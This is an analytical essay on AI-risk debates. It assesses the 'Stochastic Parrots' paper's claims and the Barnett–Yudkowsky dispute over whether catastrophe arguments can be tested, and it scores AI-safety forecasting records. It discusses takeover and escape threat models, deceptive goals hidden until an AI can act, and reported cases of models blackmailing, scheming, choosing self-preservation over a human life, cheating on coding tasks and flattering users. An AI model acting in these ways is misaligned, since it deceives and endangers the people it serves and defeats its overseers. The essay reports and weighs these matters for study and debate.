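| Misdirected effort | It is "far from clear" that larger models bring understanding closer | Doubt, with a value judgement about priorities | For the doubt: larger models gaining broad new abilities |

### How the claims stand in 2026

The general concern about environmental cost has held up better than the most striking number. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure was an automated search through many designs for a translation model, and Google engineers later calculated that the actual search had emitted only about 3 tonnes. The June article, as a commenter quoted it, attributed the high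 figure (the lifetime emissions of five cars) to training "a single large language model". Bender and colleagues gave a much smaller figure for one ordinary training run of BERT, a well-known model of the time, equal to the energy of a flight across America.

They also suggested that running models might eventually use far more energy than training them, a sensible warning about products that hundreds of millions of people would use. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Gebru now calls the damage devastating and told Duran that the AI data centres aren't really necessary. But no measurement can prove that environmental impact should be the first consideration, since someone could accept every figure and still think the benefits matter more.

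One factual premise of the paper's fairness argument has changed. Bender and colleagues asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be underwater by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. Google added Dhivehi to its translation service in 2022, so Maldivians now get some benefit from large models, though the sea is still rising.

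Much of the paper's section on encoded bias reported what researchers already knew. One earlier study had found that BERT associated phrases about disability with more negative words. The paper predicted that models would reproduce and amplify such biases when they generated text. Few people deny that models absorb prejudices from their training data, but it is still unclear how much prejudice remains after the further training that companies use to shape a chatbot's answers.

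An exchange on Hacker News shows why a single example can't establish that a model is prejudiced. One user had built a demonstration medical app around Anthropic's Claude, with a female receptionist and a male doctor. When the user typed that the receptionist, Alice, was now Doctor Alice, the model refused to release a patient's records on the grounds that she was a woman and so not a doctor. Another user asked whether the app had already given the model information about a male doctor, and whether the result would be the same with the sexes reversed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the refusal came from prejudice or from information the app had supplied.

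Some errors have gone against the 2021 prediction that models will amplify the dominant prejudices. In 2024 Google's image generator drew Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, apparently because the company had overcorrected for bias. Anyone who counts this as a success for the prediction has replaced it with the weaker claim that models will be biased somehow, which is much harder to refute. Bender and colleagues warned that auditors may miss a group they didn't think to test, so even an audit that found no bias would not refute the weaker claim.

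The worry about undocumented datasets was justified, since the biggest AI companies still don't publish full accounts of their training data. The stronger claim, that datasets would be too large to document afterwards, looks less well supported. The Allen Institute for AI has released the training data for its OLMo models, with a tool that matches a model's output to passages in that data.

According to one commenter, the June article's only example of this problem was child sexual abuse material in the training data of an image model. Stanford researchers found such material in 2023 in a public dataset of more than five billion images. The case shows that the dataset's makers hadn't checked it properly, and that outsiders could find serious problems in a huge dataset after its release, at least when its makers give them access.

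Bender and colleagues also made a riskier claim, that it "likely isn't feasible for even large corporations" to fully retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in the language of social movements. This forecast seems to have been too pessimistic. The leading companies now release new models several times a year, though not all are trained from scratch, and chatbots can also search the web. The forecast isn't among the five in the June article.

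The warning that fluent text can mislead people came true quickly. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* that they had warned of exactly this. *When you talk about these systems as conscious, you’re actually doing marketing* gives the biologist Richard Dawkins as a more recent example. Since the claim was only that fluent text *can* mislead people, one misled person was enough to make it true. Calling Lemoine and Dawkins misled also assumes that the chatbots had no mind, which is a separate claim.

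The claim that language models have no understanding has attracted the most criticism. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (*stochastic* means governed by chance). A Hacker News commenter called this the paper's most notable claim and wrote that it has "aged very poorly", because models can now prove theorems and complete complex tasks. Another replied that proving theorems must therefore not require understanding. The first commenter called that circular, because if models can't understand by definition, then whatever they do can't have required understanding.

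The paper did contain a way out of this circular reasoning. Part of its evidence that models lack understanding came from experiments in which researchers removed superficial cues from language tests and showed that the models had been relying on them. By that standard, success on a hard problem without such cues should count as evidence of understanding. Claude's part in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a strong example, since no training text contained a proof to copy.

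Bender and colleagues also made the theoretical argument that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. If understanding requires a connection to the world or an intention to communicate, a correct proof may not show that a model understands. A defender can hold this position consistently, but then has to say what evidence, if any, would count against it. The defender could also limit the claim to the models of 2021, which mostly learned from text alone. Many newer models also learn from images and from rewards for correct answers.

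Bender later made a bolder claim in a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a fortune-telling toy. Someone answering 100 yes-or-no questions by coin toss would have less than a 1 in 10^16 chance of getting at least 90 right. Current models reach that score on many sets of questions, so the literal claim is false. Perhaps she meant that the training doesn't aim at truth, so a correct answer is a by-product. That claim is more defensible, but it doesn't imply that the answers are as unreliable as a toy's.

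In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy". Also in 2026, Bender published a retrospective on it in the form of "frequently unasked questions", and Mitchell published an update, denying in its title that AI is a stochastic parrot. The original phrase described language models rather than AI in general.

Bender and colleagues asked whether researchers who used ever larger models to beat language tests had "been led down the garden path". The doubt this raised about what larger models could achieve now looks wrong, because the models they criticised were later developed into systems that prove theorems. Whether the effort was misdirected remains open, because nobody knows what the same money and talent would have achieved with smaller, carefully chosen datasets in more languages.

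"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" correctly predicted that language models would keep growing "as long as they correlate with an increase in performance". The paper's admirers could cite this forecast more often. It would have failed if companies had stopped building larger models while the gains continued.

The June article's remaining warning, about the concentration of power, goes further than the paper. Bender and colleagues wrote that high costs create barriers to entry and limit which languages benefit. This is still true of training the largest models, although anyone can now download capable Chinese ones. The article also said that Google cared most about this warning, and commenters complained that the article gave no evidence for its claims.

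### Whether these claims were cheap in 2020

The paper's best defense is that several of its claims were contested in 2020 and seem obvious only in hindsight. According to Wired (2021), a Google manager asked Gebru to confirm that she would either withdraw the paper or remove the company's name from it. Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs in the dispute. Alex Hanna, a former colleague who by then worked at the institute Gebru had founded, told Tech Brew (2023) that the paper was "pretty prescient".

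But a claim can be risky to publish and still be very likely to come true. Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, objected that the paper left out recent research, but VentureBeat, which reported his objection, said Gebru had simply drawn attention to "well-understood problems". *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, said the published version "should not really have ruffled any feathers". Even OpenAI had acknowledged some of the problems. Bender and colleagues noted that its documentation for GPT-3, then its newest language model, also said that young people and rich countries were overrepresented online.

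By 2020, specialists already accepted that models were biased and used a lot of energy. They disagreed about how much this mattered, whether companies should stop building larger models, and whether the models understood anything. Bender and colleagues deserve credit for taking clear positions on these questions, but later evidence has most weakened their position on whether models understand anything.

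The warning about fluent text in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has a better claim to foresight. People had been attributing feelings to chatbots since the 1960s, when users confided in a simple program called ELIZA, so somebody was likely to do it again. Still, Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and fifteen months after its publication Lemoine, who worked in the company's own Responsible AI organisation, claimed that LaMDA was sentient.

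## The view that catastrophe arguments cannot be tested, and the replies

Critics of language models could point to Lemoine's announcement as early confirmation of their warnings. Many sceptics complain that warnings of extinction can never be confirmed early. Only the catastrophe itself would show that the warnings were right, and no amount of good behaviour by AI systems seems to persuade the people giving the warnings that they were wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the fullest version of this complaint. Matthew Barnett, who wrote in 2024 that MIRI's theories appear unfalsifiable, founded the AI company Mechanize with his two co-authors.

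Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-authors think it comes closest to a standard case for doom, but no single text represents the views of everyone in AI safety. Refuting the book would not refute other catastrophe claims, many of which are more modest.

Readers argued about both sides' motives on the Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues. One reader distrusted the essay because Mechanize's long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy". Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and depends on donors who fear AI. Barnett replied that he had formed his views before he could profit from them, and he doubted that money explained Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky wrote that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly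 so that he would feel free to change his mind. Both sides have something to lose, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't show whether the arguments are sound.

### The gap between "before" and "after"

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers don't write an AI system's goals by hand. They train it by *gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs score better. Many different goals could produce high-scoring behaviour, so the makers can't be sure which ones it has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and had children, though it would have been hard to predict that their descendants would love ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that an AI more powerful than humanity would kill everyone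 as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Engineers usually find faults in a new machine by trying it out. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail with superintelligent AI because of a gap between "before" and "after". They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the "before" period, while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to prevent changes to its goals. The ideas then have to work "on the first try" in the "after" period, when the AI would succeed if it tried.

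If this is right, nobody can safely run the decisive test, because engineers need to know what a system does when it could take over, and they can only observe systems that couldn't. A system that shares its makers' aims will behave well both before and after it becomes able to take over, but one that behaves well because training rewarded friendly words, or because rebellion would fail, may stop once it has that ability. Both would act in much the same way today, so good behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps to tell them apart. The ratio is probably not exactly 1, because a weak system with bad aims might be poor at hiding them, so years of good behaviour should be some evidence of good aims.

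Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where they could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Engineers could watch for problems during that period and correct them. They argue that the same would be true if people genetically engineered humans to be smarter over many generations. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) includes a similar argument, "Checkpoints for Intervention", among the three it selects from the popular media.

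The book argues that slow progress wouldn't help. It compares AI to enslaved dragons, and says it wouldn't matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because the adults would "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slower growth would make dragons safer, since there are no dragons. They prefer evidence from real systems, such as OpenAI's models, which became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

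In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K., a supporter of the book, responds with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In the story, a company improves its models one after another, but nobody notices that the third generation has the wrong goals until the fourth turns against its makers. The story shows that Barnett's argument requires dangerous faults to be visible while the systems are still weak, though it isn't evidence that events will happen this way. A gradual path gives engineers more chances to look for faults, but this doesn't help if the faults aren't visible yet.

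### What the theory fails to predict

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of training supported by evidence from systems people can study now, not for a demonstration with a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for future superintelligent systems. In the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will have the wrong goals, Barnett and colleagues found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no experimental research.

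They also think the theory's one natural prediction is that AI systems will plot to kill everyone when put into situations that never came up in training, and that this prediction has failed. Millions of people put AI systems into such situations every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting. S.K. answers that no known model could survive without people or take over, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. This is a reasonable defence of the book, but if the theory predicts no plotting until plotting would succeed, the absence of plotting in today's models is not evidence for it.

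Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives, because companies repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but the suspicion is absurd without specific evidence.

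The cookie example is less damaging than it looks. We trust the colleague because we have long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned us and didn't, but nobody has experience of AI systems that could have killed everyone and chose not to. Still, the example shows that a list of possible bad motives can't establish a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares write that *most* goals compatible with friendly role-playing would end badly. To turn this into a forecast, they need a reason to think training picks more or less at random from those compatible goals.

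Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet have since insisted that their theory was compatible with both. On this view, either Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting old claims, or those claims were vague enough to fit anything.

Barnett had made a related point in the 2024 argument on LessWrong. He believed that several people at MIRI put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI, while he put it below 20%. He wrote that anyone whose model of the world supports such a confident forecast should be able to use that model to make new predictions about the years before the disaster. He knew of no such major prediction by MIRI that had come true in twenty years.

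Yudkowsky answers this kind of criticism by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other commenters gave examples where it holds. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. Someone can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict any of its moves.

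Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easy to predict and asked why AI catastrophe should be one of them. The chess comparison assumes that humans and AI systems are two opposing players, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the AI wants to win. Physicists can be confident that an atom will decay because they have observed many others decay. Another commenter pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky before impact. A good theory usually yields distinctive predictions about a few of the steps leading to an outcome, even if a forecaster doesn't know them all.

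### Alien drives or human drives

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from real systems. In an online appendix to the book they give six examples which, they say, look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
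- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours on the list are human failings, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They think the list supports a theory of "human drives", and add that such behaviour is rare.

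S.K. offers stranger cases. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Claude models left to talk to each other drifted into a state that observers called "spiritual bliss". Even the Grok case seems odd. According to S.K., the instruction behind it told the model only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, which few human employees would do if given the same instruction.

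The two sides compare the alien theory with different rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Suppose someone gives these two theories even odds, and thinks testers have an 80% chance of finding blackmail if AI has alien drives and a 40% chance if niceness is easy. Finding blackmail then raises the probability of the alien theory from 50% to 67%. But if the chance is also 80% under a theory that AI has human drives, finding blackmail does not favour alien drives over human ones. So the list is evidence against the view of the optimists Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, but most of it does not help decide what kind of drives the models have.

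By the same numbers, the alien theory should have dropped from 50% to 25% if testers had looked for blackmail and found none. Yudkowsky and Soares can count the bad behaviour as evidence for their theory only if they would have counted its absence as evidence against it. If they accept this, their theory is more testable than Barnett and colleagues say. One LessWrong commenter doubted that they accept it, and guessed that they would be just as convinced if none of the listed examples existed.

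Some of the behaviour was also known long before the theory. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. A model that cheats on a coding task today confirms what researchers in the field already expected.

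It is also unclear how reassuring it would be for AI systems to have human drives. S.K. remarks that this might make alignment no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis. A forum reader called the question of alien preferences a distraction, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Someone replied, correctly, that this is no longer the book's argument. The conclusion changes too, because tyrants have killed millions but have generally wanted somebody left to rule. An argument from human drives therefore supports a fear of tyranny better than a forecast that everyone will die.

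### Wider versions of the objection

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses the whole concern about existential risk from AI as unfounded speculation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument, using a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and find where opposing arguments diverge. In this reconstruction, he argues that the arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypothesis, and that claims of that kind are religious speculation. He adds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and that the arguments contradict themselves because they imagine a machine clever enough to destroy the world and stupid enough to follow a rule blindly.

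The models paired this argument with one by Yudkowsky from another episode. He argues that a capable AI with an internet connection could find security flaws, copy itself to a computer nobody watches closely, leave a decoy behind and improve itself until it could kill everyone. Koçak and colleagues identify two root disagreements, which are whether such arguments have testable content and whether the escape story is coherent. The pair is unusual because, across 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts.

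Andreessen's charge of contradiction is weak, because skill at reaching a goal is different from good judgement about which goals are worth reaching. Stockfish can beat any human at chess without judging whether chess matters. His point about testing is better, though it applies more to some parts of Yudkowsky's story than to others. The early steps can be tested, and the OpenAI model that got out of a sealed test in 2026 has already taken some of them. The story describes the last step, in which the AI kills everyone, just as concretely, but that doesn't make it testable.

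The academic literature has the same problem, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). In September 2024 they searched two databases of scholarly publications, found 233 items on AI and existential risk, and narrowed these to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, and frequent calculations of when disaster would strike or how likely it was. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI development depends on. The reviewers write that such future disasters "can neither be proven or disproven" and that one can only judge how plausible they are.

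That last statement is a starting assumption from the review's methods section, and some of the reviewers' own examples count against it. One of the 81 papers argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, which will be disproved if people are plainly in charge in 2101. The sample also leaves out books and blogs, where Yudkowsky and his colleagues have published most of their arguments. Still, the finding about missing background conditions is a serious criticism, because anyone who forecasts runaway progress should at least say where the electricity and chips will come from.

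### Whether untestable means false

Defenders of the catastrophe arguments often reply that a claim can be hard to check and still be true. For example, the planets were other worlds before telescopes let anyone confirm it. The reply is correct, and it answers Andreessen, who concludes that the arguments are unfounded solely because they are untestable.

This reply answers only part of the Mechanize essay. Barnett and colleagues mostly argue that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't given anyone a reason to believe them, which could be true even if the two were right by luck. But the essay sometimes goes further and calls the hypothesis that AI systems are hiding hostile motives implausible because there is no specific evidence for it. A lack of evidence leaves a hypothesis as probable as it was to begin with, so this step works only if the hypothesis started out improbable. In 2024, Barnett offered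 the good record of technological progress as a reason to think it did. Humanity has survived every earlier technology, but none of those technologies could make its own plans.

### The critics' own forecast

The denial of a catastrophe claim also needs support. "AI will not kill everyone" is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and nobody has tested it on an AI that could do so. Barnett and colleagues infer from the improvement between GPT-1 and GPT-5 that companies will be able to keep stronger systems safe in the same way. All of that improvement came before any AI was capable of killing everyone. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, their critics also rely on an untested assumption, that the trend will continue in conditions nobody has observed.

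However, the two forecasts are not equally easy to test. Barnett's position would be seriously weakened if companies suddenly found that each new model was harder to control than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares have said much less about what would count against theirs. Decades of increasingly capable and obedient systems ought to, but they could reply at any point that the gap still lay ahead. The critics deserve some credit for taking the greater risk of being publicly wrong, even though passing their tests wouldn't prove that AI is safe after the gap.

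### Judging the premises

One forum reader argued that the demand for empirical evidence misses the point, because many arguments about AI risk are logical. If a conclusion follows from true premises, nobody has to observe it. This is the most useful of the replies, since it says where to look. The book's argument, set out in steps, is open to evidence at several points:

| Step | What could test it before the gap |
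|---|---|
| Companies will build AI far more capable than people. | Measurements of progress, and of the resources it needs |
| Training will give that AI goals its makers didn't intend. | Training current systems for a goal, then watching them in unfamiliar situations |
| Engineers won't find and correct those goals in time. | Planting a hidden goal in a current model and seeing whether other engineers find it |
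| The AI will then kill everyone. | No safe test |

Critics already argue about the premises in this way. Bareis and colleagues praise a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who disputes the first step by citing slower growth in hardware and falling research productivity. Whether or not he is right about the trend, he is using evidence against a catastrophe argument, which would be impossible if such arguments were wholly untestable.

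The best exchange in the Mechanize debate is about the second step. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails because natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime, and say that children who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly, with less success. A forum reader adds that engineers may adjust every parameter, but they do so through a scoring rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, and they often choose that rule by trial and error.

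Barnett and colleagues seem right that evolution is a poor guide to how precisely engineers can shape a model, but that doesn't show that engineers can shape it precisely enough. Control over every parameter helps only to the extent that the training examples distinguish the intended goal from others that could also score well. Researchers can investigate this with experiments on real models, which would be better evidence than examples about ice cream or usury.

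### How much confidence the argument can support

An argument with several steps can't be more certain than all the steps combined. If each of the four steps in the table has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach 95%, the steps would need to average nearly 99% each. The last step has no safe test and the third has only indirect ones, so it is hard to see how anybody could be 99% sure of them. AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way, so this limits what the book's argument can show, not the total risk. None of the replies refutes this part of the Mechanize essay. Yudkowsky and Soares may have found a real danger, but their evidence doesn't support the confidence of their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

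The case for caution doesn't require that confidence. S.K. argues that building superintelligent AI would be a bad idea even if it had an 80% chance of creating a utopia and a 20% chance of committing genocide. Barnett's own estimate in 2024 was "less than 20%", which could still be a higher risk than almost any other industry would be allowed to take.

Very low estimates have the same weakness as very high ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader put the chance that a single person or AI agent will have more power than everyone else combined within ten years at less than 0.001%. The reader called this figure "just a guess" but still endorsed it. Being that sure would require knowing how AI systems behave once they are strong enough to take over, which neither optimists nor pessimists have tested.

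## The view that AI safety has earned trust through its forecasts

Nobody can yet test a forecast about AI systems strong enough to take over. But people who worry about such systems also forecast how fast AI would improve, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), argues that the results should make outsiders trust this community much more than they used to.

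Matthews, then a journalist, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015. He had expected to hear about malaria nets and the treatment of hens, but most people he met wanted to talk about AI risk. He then warned in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting people who could do a lot of good for the world's poor. Eleven years later he finds it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

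At the time of the conference, OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Matthews assumed that if AI were about to matter so much, computer scientists would be publishing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. They weren't, and he took this as evidence that AI was not about to matter that much. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. Some of the people he met at the conference staked their careers on AI. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of its model, Claude.

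This record deserves a kind of credit that few warnings of diffuse harm deserve. Predictions that AI will harm somebody usually come true, but in 2015 predictions that AI would soon transform the economy had a low base rate, because enthusiasts had been making them since the 1950s without success.

In later forecasting contests, informed people greatly underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began collecting forecasts of AI scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Some came from *superforecasters*, people who had beaten most others in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters guessed much too low. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating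 progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar surprise on a puzzle test. The best score had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, so many people expected years of slow progress, but an OpenAI model passed 75% by the end of that year.

### What Matthews takes back

Matthews retracts his dismissal of the technology, but he doesn't say he should have adopted the community's estimate of the danger, and he points out that the community never had a single estimate. The people he met shared an openness to the idea that AI might improve quickly and change society a great deal. He now listens to predictions of 30% annual economic growth but still thinks they will probably turn out wrong, and he doesn't expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert any time soon.

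Matthews's more recent examples are numerical forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from this community, made predictions for 2025 that he calls very accurate. Their main mistake was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 report *Situational Awareness* that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, investment was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

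Matthews, relying on one retrospective, writes that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions turned out right. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is less favorable. Of eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The one it rates wrong is that AI models anyone can download would become less important.

Judging a community by the members who did best is also risky. Any group with hundreds of forecasters will include some who had a good year, so a fair test would need everyone's predictions for 2025, including the forgotten ones.

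Being right about AI is also different from making it safer. One reader of the essay saw little evidence that AI safety research had reduced any risk, since companies would have wanted reliable products anyway. Another reader, who had once thought AI "a nothingburger", said whether it had done so was a different debate and sided with Matthews because the community had been right about AI's progress.

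### Conceding progress and disputing danger

Supporters of AI safety complain that some critics changed their objection when AI improved. These critics used to say that powerful AI was too far off to worry about. They then conceded that point, but objected that the remaining claim, that such AI will cause a catastrophe, is unfalsifiable. Supporters say the community therefore gets no credit for the part of its argument that people could test, and faces a new objection to the rest.

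The complaint is fair in one respect, because a critic who accepts that powerful AI is coming should become more worried about catastrophe. Suppose that in 2015 a critic saw a 10% chance of very powerful AI by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrived. Together these make a 1% chance of catastrophe by that route. If the critic now thinks powerful AI is almost certain by 2040 and has learned nothing else, the estimate should rise to almost 10%, even though nobody can test the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives.

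But the complaint doesn't apply to critics who expected rapid progress. Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize agree with Yudkowsky that AI will become enormously capable, but disagree with him about what happens next. Rapid progress is about equally probable on both views, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is strong evidence against people who thought AI would stall, but almost no evidence for pessimists over optimists who also expected it.

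### Four conditions for a track record

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), an essay by a forecaster who writes as Jotto, compares some AI forecasting to bad financial commentary. A pundit keeps saying that something bad is brewing in the markets and that nobody can predict when a recession will come. Whenever prices fall, the pundit takes credit. Jotto thinks forecasters deserve prestige only if their forecasts meet four conditions:

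- They put the forecasts on record in advance.
- The wording is clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened.
- The forecasts include probabilities and numbers, so that others can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.
- There are enough forecasts to rule out luck and selective quotation.

Jotto mainly criticizes Yudkowsky, who had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public predictions. As AI improved, they kept moving their expected dates for advanced AI closer. Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent his life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", but he hadn't entered forecasts of his own. He explained elsewhere that he avoided naming years, partly for fear that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", though he did say he seemed to expect advanced AI well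 before 2050. Jotto answers that Yudkowsky can't know how good his intuitions are if he never tests them.

In the comments, Yudkowsky claimed one success. In April 2022 he had asked whether Metaculus could forecast what its own forecast would be in three years, implying that the date would move again, and it moved a month later. Another commenter replied that this showed no unusual foresight, because most Metaculus users would also have predicted a move of that size within three years. Yudkowsky had not given a probability or a size, so it is hard to say how much credit he deserves.

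Yudkowsky did make one forecast that others can score. He agreed to a bet with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects a more gradual transition to powerful AI, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, with Christiano putting the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability, the result favours his view by two to one, which is weak evidence. Christiano had said in advance that the result would be mostly noise.

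### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, went through Yudkowsky's older writing and found several dramatic forecasts that had gone badly:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought human extinction would follow by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
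- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team making a breakthrough in a basement with little computing power. Their program would rewrite its own code and become vastly more capable within a short time.

The first two forecasts failed. The third could still come true, but progress since 2008 has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power, as Hanson's side of the debate suggested. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in the early 2010s, when he put the chance of doom at around 50%. The arguments of that time relied on AI improving very suddenly, which many researchers no longer expect.

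Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky's forecasting record is mixed at best and that he tends to hold dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel admits that he chose the worst examples and that a complete survey would make the record look better. He still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he calls extremely high.

Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, and the 2001 passage describes its dates as "only a guess" that depended on funding. Hanson also made mistakes, such as expecting AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, when in fact language models used ordinary writing first.

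The nanotechnology forecast is still the most relevant, because Yudkowsky was predicting extinction from a new technology within about a decade. The technology didn't arrive, so nobody learned whether it would have killed everyone. He was right that AI would arrive, but nobody has learned whether it will kill everyone either. The two forecasts therefore test his judgement of whether a technology will arrive, but not of what a powerful technology does afterwards.

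### Judgements without numbers

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Garfinkel, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for work on new questions, since people with no embarrassing forecasts have usually made no big claims. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thinks outsiders should rely on people like him mainly to find out which ideas deserve attention. Ngo thinks Yudkowsky did very well on that measure, because he took the risk from AI seriously long before most people who now work on it.

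Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that the exact probabilities matter to anyone making a decision. Suppose a charity is considering funding work to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. The work loses half its value if there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone first, and if the chance is 99.99%, it matters in only 1 case out of 10,000. A charity that accepted Yudkowsky's idea but not his number would spend its money very differently from one that accepted both.

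Other people defended qualitative judgement in the discussion of Jotto's essay. One commenter imagined somebody in 1970 predicting that computers would advance more than rockets. This person would clearly have been right, but the prediction is hard to turn into a precise question even now. Any measure, such as money spent or patents granted, might give the wrong answer for an irrelevant reason.

The example is persuasive, and the conference Matthews attended in 2015 is a similar case. His article from the time records that the community expected AI to matter enormously and that a well-informed outsider thought this was a mistake. It would be unreasonable to ignore that because nobody attached a percentage to it. But one correct forecast, however important, can't show whether the same people are right nine times out of ten when they feel 90% sure, which an outsider needs to know before adopting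 anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

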